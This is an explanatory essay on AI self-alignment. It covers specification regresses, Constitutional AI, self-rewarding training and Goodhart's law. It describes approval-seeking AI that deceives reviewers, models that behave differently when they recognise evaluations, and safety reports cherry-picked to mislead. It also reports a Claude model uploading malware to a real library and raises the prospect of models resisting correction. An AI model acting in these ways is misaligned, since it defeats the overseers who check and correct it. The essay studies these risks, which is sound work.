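# Can an advanced AI be trusted to align itself? Weak oracles, powerful optimisers and the limits of self-alignment

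## What it means for an AI to align itself

Self-alignment is a family of proposals in AI safety in which an AI system specifies, produces or checks its own alignment or that of its successor. An AI is aligned when it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. Researchers make these proposals because they worry that developers may eventually build systems whose work no person can fully follow, and that only another AI may then be able to make those systems safe.

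Researchers define "alignment" in several ways, not all of them compatible. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an expert statement of research priorities, a common definition covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. Scientists still do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so most current research aims only to make AI behave as intended. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer in fact prefers oranges, because it is mistaken only about a fact. An aligned assistant may likewise try to build an aligned AI and end up building an unaligned one, a failure that matters a good deal for self-alignment.

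An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. The definition goes back to *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who thought such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but still dangerous. People act on an oracle's answers, and *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) lists bribery, blackmail and feigned benevolence among the ways an oracle might use those answers to escape confinement.

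An optimiser is a system that searches many options for those that score highest on some measure. For example, a route planner compares thousands of routes across a city and returns the quickest. A system can be both an oracle and an optimiser if it searches many possible answers for the best one.

A specification is a written or formal statement of what a system should or must not do. Several AI companies write specifications for their models and publish at least parts of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Schools, for example, use exam marks as a proxy for learning. A checker is the person, program or AI that accepts or rejects an output, as a building inspector does with a new house.

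### The laboratory's request

A laboratory might have a capable AI and plan to build a more capable successor. The staff cannot say exactly what goals the successor should have, and they do not know how to train a system to keep reliably to the goals they choose. So they ask the current system for a statement of goals, a design for a successor that would pursue them, and evidence that the design works. The evidence might include test results and a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular setting. The staff review this material and decide whether to build the successor.

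Asking an AI to align itself combines three jobs that engineers have long kept separate: specifying what a system should do, producing it, and checking it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute follows the same division in its account of how to develop trustworthy AI. It also distinguishes verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification was the right one. Both are needed because an AI could follow its written goals exactly and still be a disaster if the goals were wrong and nobody noticed.

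People can give an AI some of these jobs and keep others. Much of the confusion about self-alignment comes from treating very different divisions of labour as one proposal.

| Version | Who specifies | Who produces | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of a known fault | People, who name the fault and choose the tests | AI agents | Tests that people chose beforehand |
| Goals written by the AI | The AI | People, with or without AI help | People, who approve or reject the text |
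| Staged handover | People at first, later the agents | AI agents | People, using safety cases that the agents help to build, until the handover |
| Full self-alignment | The AI | The AI | The AI, with people left to accept or refuse |

Work on the modest end of this range already exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devise training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery, which are then tested on benchmarks that people specified in advance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes and criticises the staged handover, in which developers build agents that can do practical alignment work, use them to assemble safety cases for each new generation, and hand over the main responsibility for research once the agents outperform people at every relevant task. Even under full self-alignment, staff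 still decide whether to accept the answer. How much protection this gives depends on whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Why the idea appeals

People are bad at writing down what they want. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine called the Outcome Pump, which steers events towards whatever future scores highest on a function its user defines. As a safeguard, the function gives a huge negative score to any future in which the user presses a Regret Button. The machine avoids this penalty by making a burning beam fall on the user before they can reach the button. The function allows this because it measures only whether the button is pressed, not whether the user has cause for regret.

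A neighbour who hears that someone's mother is trapped in a burning house understands the goal without needing a function to define it. The neighbour already knows that she should come out alive, that throwing her from an upper window is a bad way to get her out, and many other things nobody would think to mention. A very capable AI would know them too. It could read the laboratory's draft goals, see where the wording differs from the intention, and raise cases that the staff had never considered. In that sense, it might understand what the staff want better than they can express it.

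A second attraction applies if the problem is too hard to solve. Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), argues that people should aim to get help from somewhat less powerful systems in making the most powerful possible AI safe when the time comes, rather than try to work out how to do it now. If those systems tried their hardest and could find no safe way forward, people working alone would hardly have done better. This argument holds only if the systems really are trying their hardest on people's behalf.

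### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The appeal of self-alignment rests on what the AI knows, but knowing people well also makes it easier to deceive them. Alignment, in Christiano's sense, concerns what an AI is trying to do, which he explicitly distinguishes from what it knows. He says that an assistant who learns everything about its employer will make fewer mistakes but will be no more aligned than before.

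An instruction to do whatever the developers really mean does not close the gap by itself, because it only works on a system already disposed to follow it in the intended sense. Developers have to create that disposition during training, using the understanding they have at the time. They cannot use a successor's insight to decide how to train that successor. If they rely on the current system's insight instead, the same doubt applies to whatever made the current system trustworthy.

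Training a system towards a target does not automatically make that target the system's goal. Christiano compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness without producing people who try to maximise it. A laboratory that rewards answers its reviewers like may get a system that tries to give good answers or, without any plot or malice, one that tries to give answers reviewers like. A milder form of this problem is already familiar. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that a chatbot whose training rewards users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions.

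Some critics think present-day language models have made this line of argument outdated. Much of the older writing assumed that programmers would write an AI's goal by hand and that the machine would then maximise it exactly as written. Developers now train models on human text and human feedback, and these critics say the resulting systems not only understand what users meant but generally do it. The objection is strong against the idea that a machine will follow the letter of every request and ignore its intent. It reassures the laboratory less, because the staff have mostly seen the current system do well on requests whose results they could judge, and they are now asking for something whose result they may be unable to judge.

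Suppose the staff do not know whether the current system is aligned and trying to give them a sound design, or seeking approval and trying to get its design accepted. Both kinds of system can predict what the reviewers will look for, so both will supply clear goals, sensible safeguards, good test results and frank-sounding remarks about remaining risks. Honest work is also the surest way to win approval wherever the reviewers can check well, so the two systems' answers can differ only where the reviewers check badly or not at all.

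A calculation with invented numbers shows why a convincing answer is weak evidence that a system is aligned. Suppose the staff begin by thinking that the system is equally likely to be aligned or approval-seeking. An aligned system would produce a convincing answer 95 times in 100, and an approval-seeking one, which puts all its effort into being convincing, would do so 99 times in 100. After receiving a convincing answer, the staff should put the chance that the system is aligned at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%, slightly lower than where they started. Now suppose they have a test that aligned systems pass 95 times in 100 and approval-seeking systems only 20 times in 100. A pass raises the chance to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. The staff therefore need evidence that the two kinds of system would produce at substantially different rates. Such tests are hard to keep effective.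 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are increasingly likely to recognise certain tasks as evaluations and to behave differently on them than on similar tasks in ordinary use.

A system that isn't trying to mislead anyone can also give a convincing wrong answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* bases its argument on tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. If people misjudge such work, agents that learn from human data will make errors that people also miss, and the safety case will contain those errors. The staff could then believe that a badly misaligned successor was safe, even though no human or machine had tried to deceive them.

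The laboratory wants help because the design it needs is rare among all possible designs and its own staff cannot find it. Finding it requires strong optimisation, which creates the central difficulty common to these problems. A system that searches powerfully enough to find the design may also find goals that fit the wording of the request but not its intention, weak evidence that still satisfies the reviewers, or a way around the limits the staff have placed on it. A weaker system would put less strain on the safeguards but might be unable to find the design.

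### What would count as success

How serious the difficulty is depends on what the laboratory has to achieve. Carlsmith sets out two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety, in his narrow sense, means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, with "superintelligent" meaning vastly better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Losing Safety counts as failure, but solving the problem requires people to achieve both goals while building superintelligent agents and becoming able to draw out their main useful abilities safely.

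He also considers other outcomes acceptable. People could avoid the problem, in his terms, by not building superintelligent agents, or handle it by building them and safely using them only for limited work, such as mathematics. They could also give up some of the benefits for safety. His central concern is that pursuing Benefits can lead to failure on Safety. A laboratory under no pressure to obtain the benefits could decide not to build the successor.

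This standard is lower than the one assumed in much of the older debate. Carlsmith calls the stricter standard "complete alignment", meaning that an AI fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection, so that they could let it optimise without limit and never correct it again. The argument for requiring this is roughly that nobody will be able to contain or correct a superintelligence, that it will pursue its long-term goals to the extreme, and that any flaw in those goals will therefore ruin the future. Carlsmith doesn't assume any of these steps. He thinks that limits on an AI's options may still help, as may motives such as a firm refusal to lie, and that people should not give up on being able to correct a system or switch it off. He pictures humans still trying to understand and steer events, with AI systems as very able assistants.

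Good motives may not be necessary for keeping an AI under control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats alignment with the developer as sufficient but not necessary for control, since strong enough safety measures might control an unaligned system. The paper acknowledges continuing disagreement about whether any measures would be strong enough for a highly capable system.

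The lower standard is still demanding. The laboratory must produce a successor that will not seize power and whose abilities the staff can safely use, though the successor need not be fit to hold unlimited power. Carlsmith also requires such systems to be willing to help keep the next generation safe and useful, which bears directly on self-alignment. Success in his sense would give people trustworthy help in dealing with reckless competitors and keeping AI safe over the long term, including help from a system prepared to report that it cannot make its successor safe. It would not guarantee that either problem is solved.

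## Asking an AI to write its own goals

The laboratory first asked for a statement of the goals its successor should have. Proposals to give this job to a machine are more than twenty years old, and the early ones were more ambitious than anything a company now attempts. In these proposals, people describe a process that would produce the right goals, and the AI works out what that process would produce.

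### Describing the goals indirectly

Yudkowsky set out the best-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with a person who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense the person wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of want a "volition". He proposes that an AI should predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI should then act where the predicted wishes agree.

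Yudkowsky expected the AI's predictions of what people would want to be messy, and he named three kinds of trouble. "Spread" is the AI's uncertainty about what someone would want. "Muddle" is contradiction within the predicted wishes. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the person as they are today. He also thought stopping an action should take less agreement than starting one.

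Under this scheme, people don't need to say what a good future looks like, but they still have to write down whose wishes count, which changes the extrapolation may make to a person, and how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. The AI supplies the facts, the psychology and the predictions.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general strategy "indirect normativity". He argued that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding out what is true, so people should leave it as much of the work as they safely can. One option is to have the AI follow humanity's extrapolated volition. Another is to tell it to do whatever is morally right. This leaves the AI even more of the work, because people would have to supply only that phrase and some way of fixing what they mean by it. But the morally right action might be terrible for humans. If morality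 required as much pleasure as possible, for example, the AI might replace people with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom therefore also considered having the AI rule out whatever is morally impermissible and follow humanity's extrapolated volition among the remaining options.

Both proposals depend on English phrases. Christiano tried to avoid them in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012) by defining the goal mathematically in three steps.

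1. People record a great deal of one person's behaviour: what the person saw and heard, and how they responded. A rule that favours simple explanations then picks out a mathematical function, H, that reproduces the record and stands in for the person.
2. They define an imaginary setting in which H can deliberate for as long as it likes with enormous computing power.
3. At the end of its deliberation H outputs a utility function, U, which gives every possible course of events a score. The AI's goal is to make the expected value of U as high as possible.

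Nobody ever runs this process, so the AI has to reason about U as a mathematician reasons about a number too large to write out. People supply the record, the rule for choosing H and the definition of the setting, and the AI estimates the result and acts on its estimate. One advantage is that the AI cannot change its goal by persuading living people, because they fixed U when they wrote the definition. The weak point is H, because a function can match every response in the record and still behave quite differently from the person in a setting unlike any they have experienced, such as one with unlimited time to deliberate.

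### The regress of interpretation

"Work out what we would want" is itself an instruction, and an AI can misread it. For example, Yudkowsky's phrase "if we knew more" could mean if we had spent years studying the question and arguing with one another, or if we had heard the most persuasive case the AI could make for each option. Under the second reading, the AI's choice of arguments could settle the outcome.

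Yudkowsky saw the problem and added that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to. But the AI has to choose a reading of the instruction before it can predict which reading people would want. Suppose the laboratory's system adopts the persuasion reading. It predicts what people would think after hearing the strongest arguments on every subject, including the strongest argument for extrapolating by persuasion, and finds that they would approve of its reading. Another system adopts the study reading, predicts what people would think after years of open discussion, and finds that they would approve of open discussion. Both systems truthfully report that their reading passed the test, so the added clause does not settle which reading to use.

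Both readings could be fixed points of Yudkowsky's clause, in the mathematical sense that applying the clause to either one would return it unchanged. The laboratory could add an instruction about how to apply the clause, but the system would have to interpret that too. Adding text may rule out some bad readings, but it cannot guarantee that only good ones remain.

Human instructions have the same gap. A recipe that calls for a pinch of salt relies on the cook having seen a pinch, and a definition in the cookbook couldn't replace that experience. People rely on shared habits to avoid an endless chain of definitions. Defenders of indirect specification can fairly reply that language models have learned many of those habits from human text, so a present-day system would start with a sensible interpretation of its instructions far more often than a program written by hand in 2004.

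Another way out of the loop is for the AI to ask a person. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, applies a small version of extrapolated volition to everyday requests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reports that the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection. The user's reply is independent of the model's interpretation and can overturn it. This works well for a request to delete some files, but less well for the goals of a superintelligence, because what the AI predicts people would want may be too far from what they want now for anyone to judge the prediction. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper discusses a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome and could veto it, but that person would face the same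 difficulty.

He later described extrapolated volition as a target for developers who already trust their ability to align a superintelligence with something very complicated, and he advised against trying it first. If he is right, extrapolated volition cannot help a laboratory that is still looking for a way to align its successor.

### Why self-approval is weak evidence

Asking a system whether it approves of its own goals does not help much either. Imagine that one hospital system pursues patients' long-term health and another pursues the number of patients whom the hospital records as recovered. If the staff ask each system whether they should replace its goal, each will judge the change by the goal it already has, and both will say no. The first will object because patients would be worse off, and the second because the hospital would record fewer recoveries, though the second may well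 mention the patients when it explains itself.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites formal models of self-modification in which idealised agents preserve their goals under certain conditions. This is reassuring if the goal is good, but an agent would preserve a bad goal for the same reasons. If aligned and misaligned systems endorse their goals equally often, an endorsement, like a convincing answer, gives the staff no reason to change their estimate of whether the system is aligned.

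*Can AI models consent to their own constitutions?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents work by Nick Caputo, who starts from an old constitutional paradox in which "the people" authorise a constitution that defines who "the people" are. An AI's consent to its founding document raises a similar problem, because developers use the document to train the system whose consent they then seek. Caputo still thinks consent matters, partly because systems that understand and agree with their principles may follow them more reliably and apply them better to new cases.

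*Constitutional AI Alignment*, an essay that defends written principles, argues that giving an AI the reasons for its rules should help it extend them to unfamiliar situations and make its behaviour more stable when it reflects on them. If so, developers have a good reason to explain their rules. But stability also preserves whatever the training produced, including any mistakes.

A system's objections can be more useful than its approval. If the laboratory's system points out that two of its draft goals conflict in a particular case, the staff can check the case themselves without having to trust the system. But a misaligned system can choose which objections to raise.

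### Models that criticise and grade themselves

Current practice is much more modest than extrapolated volition. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Constitutional AI*, a method for training a model to be harmless without people labelling its harmful answers. People write a short list of principles, and the model applies them in two stages.

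In the first stage, the model answers requests designed to draw out harmful replies. The program then shows it one of the principles and prompts it to criticise its answer and write a better one. After one or more rounds, the researchers train the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers use these choices to train a second model to score answers. They then train the first model to produce high-scoring answers through reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. People write the principles, but an AI interprets them in many thousands of cases.

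The method is still in use. Fortune (2026) describes the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 as central to training in which Claude criticises and revises its own responses. The text has changed a great deal since 2023. *Living constitutions* (2026) compares it with the 2023 version, a set of short, precise rules addressed to an AI judge, with material selected from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules that the AI company DeepMind wrote for its Sparrow chatbot. The 2026 version is addressed to Claude and relies on broad values and good judgement. It is 28,977 words long, according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026).

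Longer explanations may reduce misreadings, but broad values leave the model more to interpret. For example, "choose the less threatening answer" settles more cases without further interpretation than "act wisely" does.

Humans still wrote this document, so in practice the AI interprets goals that people have specified. Its primary author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, according to *Living constitutions*, and Carlsmith (2026) mentions in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that he helped. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official.

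The constitution also contains a safeguard against self-approval. In the passages that *Constitutional adapters* reproduces, Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight above its broader ethical principles for now, because its values may have flaws that it cannot see. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine that oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning. These passages ask Claude to discount its own endorsement of its values, but they do not establish whether training makes it do so.

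Self-rewarding training leaves more of the work to the AI. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University first trained a model on a small set of human examples. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training produced several answers to each prompt and graded them out of five. The researchers then trained it to prefer its highest-graded answers to its lowest-graded ones, and repeated the cycle with the new version. Over three versions, its win rate against a GPT-4 model on a standard test rose from about 10% to about 20%. However, its answers also became more than twice as long, and an AI judged the test. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the AI judge's biases rather than better answers, which would be selection for errors in the scoring.

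*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) shows mathematically that a single round of self-rewarding training depends heavily on the quality of the starting model and can fail badly if that model is poor. With repeated rounds, the starting model's influence shrinks exponentially, and the error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many. The paper attributes this improvement to training that steers the model towards internal consistency. However, a student who marks their own essays can bring the essays and the marks into perfect agreement while misunderstanding the subject. The theory explains why repeated training converges, but gives less reason to think that it converges on what people intended. The regress may therefore remain even when the influence of a poor starting model fades.

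### Drift and self-preference

A model that helps to train its successor may also pass on more of itself than anyone requested. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studied models that had been given different ideas of what they are. Those with a plural self-conception, which count more than one entity as themselves, accepted replacement by their other selves and preferred to replicate themselves. If such a model counted its successor as one of those selves, it would have a reason to reproduce itself in the successor instead of following the requirements that people gave it. Even if the current model has no hostile aim, the laboratory may therefore get a successor with that model's goals instead of the right ones.

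Misalignment can also build up when a model learns from its own outputs round after round, even when the process is benign, according to *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026). The survey of recursive self-improvement cites further work in which measures of alignment shifted over a limited series of updates, and notes that nobody yet knows what happens over longer ones. A more serious possibility, according to the survey, is that an AI revising its own method of improvement relaxes its standard for accepting changes, so that every later version has to pass only the weaker standard. The survey's test for such a revision is whether it keeps the goals that people authorised, or changes them only with human permission.

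Developers can try to measure drift as they go. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for safeguarding repeated self-improvement, scores each version of a model on the quality of its answers, whether it respects set constraints, and its drift, Δ(θ₀, θₜ), which is how far the model after *t* rounds deviates from the initial model. The drift score could alert staff to a change, but it doesn't show whether the change was for the better. A model that was misaligned at the start and never changed would show no drift.

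### When models edit their own principles

In all these methods, humans still decide the principles. A 2026 experiment came closer to the laboratory's request by having models edit the documents that define their guiding principles. The results were more encouraging than the theory might suggest. Naam (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* that every model tested added rules to make itself more honest and to protect humans from harm more diligently, and put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created it.

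Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, calls the outcome surprisingly positive, though he also warns about Anthropic and loss of control. He is not a neutral observer. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues for spreading AI capabilities widely and treats concentrated power as the greatest risk, so models that rank the public above their makers support his case. That doesn't make the finding wrong. It counts against the simple fear that any model allowed to rewrite its rules will loosen them, since everyone would rightly have taken it as bad news if the models had deleted their rules about honesty.

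It is harder to tell what the edits reveal about the models' motives, because training had already pushed models in the same direction. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that Claude's constitution encourages refusal when the model's values are at stake, and compares Claude with a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. A Claude model that strengthens such rules may simply have learned the document well. If ten models all learned from similar text about how a good AI behaves, their agreement may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten independent ones.

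An approval-seeking system would probably make the same edits, since almost any reviewer would welcome them. The setting matters too. Mowshowitz, in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, warns that what models say about their inner lives depends heavily on the context of the conversation. Asking a model to revise its own principles is an unusually clear invitation to show good character.

One of the reported changes, putting society above the company, would be admirable if the company asked for help with something corrupt. But the company also corrects the model and can switch it off. A model that gives less weight to the company's wishes and more to its own duty to protect people might someday decide that protecting people requires it to resist correction. Anthropic's rule about oversight exists for that case, so whether and how each model changed the oversight rules matters more for safety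 than how many honesty rules it added.

The staff could get better evidence by giving models a document with bad principles and seeing whether they repair the principles or only polish the text. They could also train a model on its own edited text and then measure what it does. If a model removed a harmful rule from a document it had been trained to follow, that would be evidence that it can repair bad principles, which the staff can't get from watching a model add to rules it already had.

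### From written principles to behaviour

The gap between a model's written principles and its behaviour can be measured, and it has been shrinking. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports tests in which an automated auditor put models through scenarios built to provoke violations. The researchers then checked suspicious transcripts against the relevant document. On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's Model Spec, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2, and the severity of the worst violation fell from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale. The researchers could not isolate the cause of these gains from outside. Because the scenarios were adversarial, the rates do not show how often the models break their principles in ordinary use.

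These are good results for verification, but they leave validation untouched: a model could follow a bad document 98% of the time.

A model can also break a rule it would readily endorse. The *Harvard Gazette* reports that Mythos 5, an advanced Claude model, persuaded itself that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. The library removed it within an hour, but the upload arguably violated one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. The model was mistaken about a fact, like the assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges, and better wording of the prohibition would not have corrected the mistake. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told the same audience at Harvard that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution all the time.

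### Human concepts and a superintelligence's options

Even if an AI faithfully follows well-chosen principles, they might not fit the choices it faces. One philosophical thought experiment explores what it would have meant for ants to create humans and align them successfully, through imagined memoirs of humans who are aligned with ants in different ways. The first narrator is building a bridge for the colony, hears that an anteater is near and rushes to kill it, caring more about the kill than about the spears flying past. This human is a triumph by the standards an ant might write down, but this is an absurd use of a human life. Other versions of alignment have problems too, and the conclusion is that no version seems completely satisfactory.

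Careful drafting wouldn't remove the difficulty. Ants might ask for food, safety and a growing colony. Humans could respond by breeding ants that need less food, moving every colony into a climate-controlled building or altering ants so that they never feel alarm. An ant's concerns don't settle whether any of these would be good for ants, because no ant ever faced the choice. Extrapolating the ants' wishes doesn't obviously help, since an ant that knew enough to have a view on genetic engineering would hardly be an ant any more. The gap between the ants and their extrapolated selves, which Yudkowsky calls "distance", would be enormous.

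A superintelligence might similarly have options that words such as "harm", "consent" or "person" don't describe well. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies on human concepts by default, and gives the role of human text in Claude's training as a reason. This default is sensible for a model that mostly does human tasks. The training also makes our position different from that of the ants, who did not train humans on their own writings and could not answer questions about what they meant. People can reflect, argue and extend old concepts to new cases, as courts have done with privacy since the invention of the telephone.

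But they need time to do it, and they need the system to bring them the cases their concepts don't cover instead of deciding those cases itself. A laboratory that accepts a final statement of goals from its current system gives up that chance. The laboratory would do better to ask for goals that its staff can revise and a successor that accepts the revisions.

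## How strong optimisation defeats an imperfect check

Even with goals they can revise later, the staff must still accept or reject the design that the current system offers for the successor. A system that works hard at this job will produce many candidate designs, estimate how the reviewers would score each one, and submit the one with the highest estimated score.

That last step causes trouble even when the reviewers are competent, because a score reflects both a candidate's quality and the reviewers' mistakes. Searching for the highest score selects for quality, but also for mistakes in the candidate's favour. An employer who interviews ten people and hires the best performer will probably get someone fairly good who was having a good day. Interviewing ten thousand would get the employer someone better, who was almost certainly having an extraordinary day.

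The general rule, which economists call Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, *Extinction Risks from AI*, 2024). David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the law into variants in 2018. In the regressional variant, the winner of a large contest, such as a round of job interviews, usually owes part of its score to luck, so its true quality is closer to the average than the score suggests.

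In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a measure works over the range where people tested it and fails beyond that range. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes an image model that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs and came to associate insects with foliage. The model may therefore miss an insect against an unusual background, which does little harm as long as most insects sit on leaves. But a search for the picture that scores highest as an insect could end with a picture of leaves.

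In the adversarial variant, someone knows the measure and wants something other than what it is meant to track. A school whose funding depends on exam results can raise its average by teaching well or by encouraging its weakest pupils to stay at home on exam day.

### When the errors are luck

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000,000 is 4.86 above it, so the winner's expected score is about 4.6 in the first case and 6.9 in the second. Because quality and error have the same spread, on average half of the winner's score is error.

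| Candidates searched | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality a perfect check would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

This is mostly good news for the laboratory. The larger search still finds a better design, and its quality is only about 30% lower than a perfect check would have achieved. The staff's main problem is overconfidence, because that design scores 6.9 but its true quality is only 3.4. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The standard remedy is to mark down high scores, which here means halving them.

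Marking down the scores corrects the estimate, but the same candidate still wins. To mark them down by the right amount, the staff have to know how large the errors are. If the errors had three times the spread of quality, quality would account for only a tenth of the winning score, and staff who halved the score would still greatly overestimate the winner's quality.

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve allows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. Among a million candidates, the largest error will then be around 1,000, and the second largest will usually be hundreds of points smaller. The best and worst candidates differ in quality by only about ten points, so the candidate with the largest error wins almost regardless of its quality. Its expected quality is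 therefore close to 0, about the same as a random candidate's. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten candidates would have gained some quality, but choosing from a million loses nearly all of that gain.

A reviewer could make this kind of error if one passage in a safety report were so persuasive that they didn't read the rest carefully. Reviewers who knew that their errors had heavy tails could reject implausibly high scores and choose among the moderately high ones, but they would need to know a lot about their own blind spots to do this.

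The winner is still no worse on average than a random pick, because in this model the errors are independent of quality. A search can do worse than chance only if it encounters errors that favour bad candidates or is directed towards finding them.

### When the optimiser looks for the errors

Now suppose there are 1,000,000 possible designs for the successor and only 100 are good. The checker is excellent by ordinary standards. It passes all 100 good designs and only 0.1% of the 999,900 bad ones, or about 1,000. If the staff draw at random from the roughly 1,100 designs that pass, they get a good one about 9% of the time.

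Suppose instead that an optimiser chooses which passing design to submit and prefers a bad one. About 1,000 bad designs pass, so the staff never get a good one.

The staff respond by making the checker 100 times stricter, so that only about ten bad designs pass. A design picked at random from those that pass is now good about 91% of the time (100/110). But the optimiser needs only one bad design that passes, so the staff's chance of getting a good design from it is still zero. Tests on random designs would show a large improvement even though the laboratory was no safer.

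To protect themselves, the staff would have to stop every bad design. If the checker's errors are independent and each bad design has one chance in 100,000 of passing, as with the stricter checker, the probability that none passes is about 0.005%. If each has one chance in 100 million, that probability rises to about 99%. If the optimiser had a thousand times as many bad designs to choose from, the staff would need a checker a thousand times stricter again to keep it there.

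This argument assumes that the optimiser prefers bad designs. If it had no preference among passing designs, the staff would do as well as if they had picked one at random, and if it preferred good designs, it would submit one. The checker therefore gives the least protection against the systems that make a check necessary. The large gap between a random choice and an optimised one is also the reason for quantilizers, which pick at random from the high-scoring options instead of taking the top one.

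### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong applied this reasoning to whole futures in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), which imagines people choosing among possible worlds by inspecting them. A "siren world" is a terrible world that some intelligence has designed to look wonderful wherever people inspect it. A "marketing world" looks better than it is because the search selected for attractive features, without any intent to deceive.

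A statement of goals can have the same fault. Suppose the staff try each draft on 200 imaginary cases and keep the one whose answers they like best. A system that can predict their reactions could write a draft that gives appealing answers in all 200 and permits something dreadful in a case nobody thought of. The staff might read that draft closely and find nothing wrong with any sentence.

Safety reports leave even more room to mislead because they summarise other work. The system could run fifty versions of an honesty test and report only the three on which the successor did best. The staff could reproduce all three results, and every statement in the report could be true. This could happen without a hostile motive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that training for human approval will concentrate errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

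The staff should ask for the raw data from all fifty tests. The choice of which fifty tests to design could still mislead them, but having the data removes an easier way to do so.

### A search engine for the reviewers

The staff might do better if they had the same search power as the system they were checking. Christiano studies a simplified version of this question in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*. He imagines a magic box, Opt, that takes a program for scoring strings of *n* bits and returns the string with the highest score. Trying every string would take 2ⁿ evaluations, but the box uses only as much computation as *n* evaluations. For strings of 100 bits, that is equivalent to 100 evaluations instead of about 10³⁰.

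Using the box twice is enough to build an unaligned AI. The first use finds a program that predicts the data from a set of sensors, including a channel that carries a reward signal. The second finds a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward in the world the program predicts. If the policy plans far ahead and cannot easily tamper with the reward channel, it may seek influence because influence helps it earn reward.

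Christiano asks whether people could use the same box to build an AI that acquires influence just as effectively, but uses that influence to give them security and time to reflect, and still responds to their instructions. He also wants the safe version to need hardly any more resources than the unsafe one, so that it can compete.

His tentative idea is to have the box find a policy that answers questions using everything the unaligned policy knows. People could then ask it what they should do. But someone has to write a scoring function that good answers maximise, and the box will return whatever scores highest, even if it exploits a mistake in the function. He leaves the problem open and says that a clear argument that it can't be solved would also be useful.

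The discussion below the post suggests that reviewers could use the box themselves. If they can test whether a policy behaves badly on a given input, they can use the box to search for any input on which it does. If the box finds one, they don't run the policy. The worst outcome is then a system that does nothing, which is much better than a dangerous one.

One commenter objects that a deceptive policy might behave well on an input because people can test it there. Another points out that the box can look for flaws in a finished policy but cannot search directly for a policy without flaws, because that would require running the box inside the function given to it. For the laboratory, a powerful search could expose faults that the staff would recognise on sight, but it would not help with a design whose faults they would mistake for strengths.

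### Does every goal fail under enough pressure?

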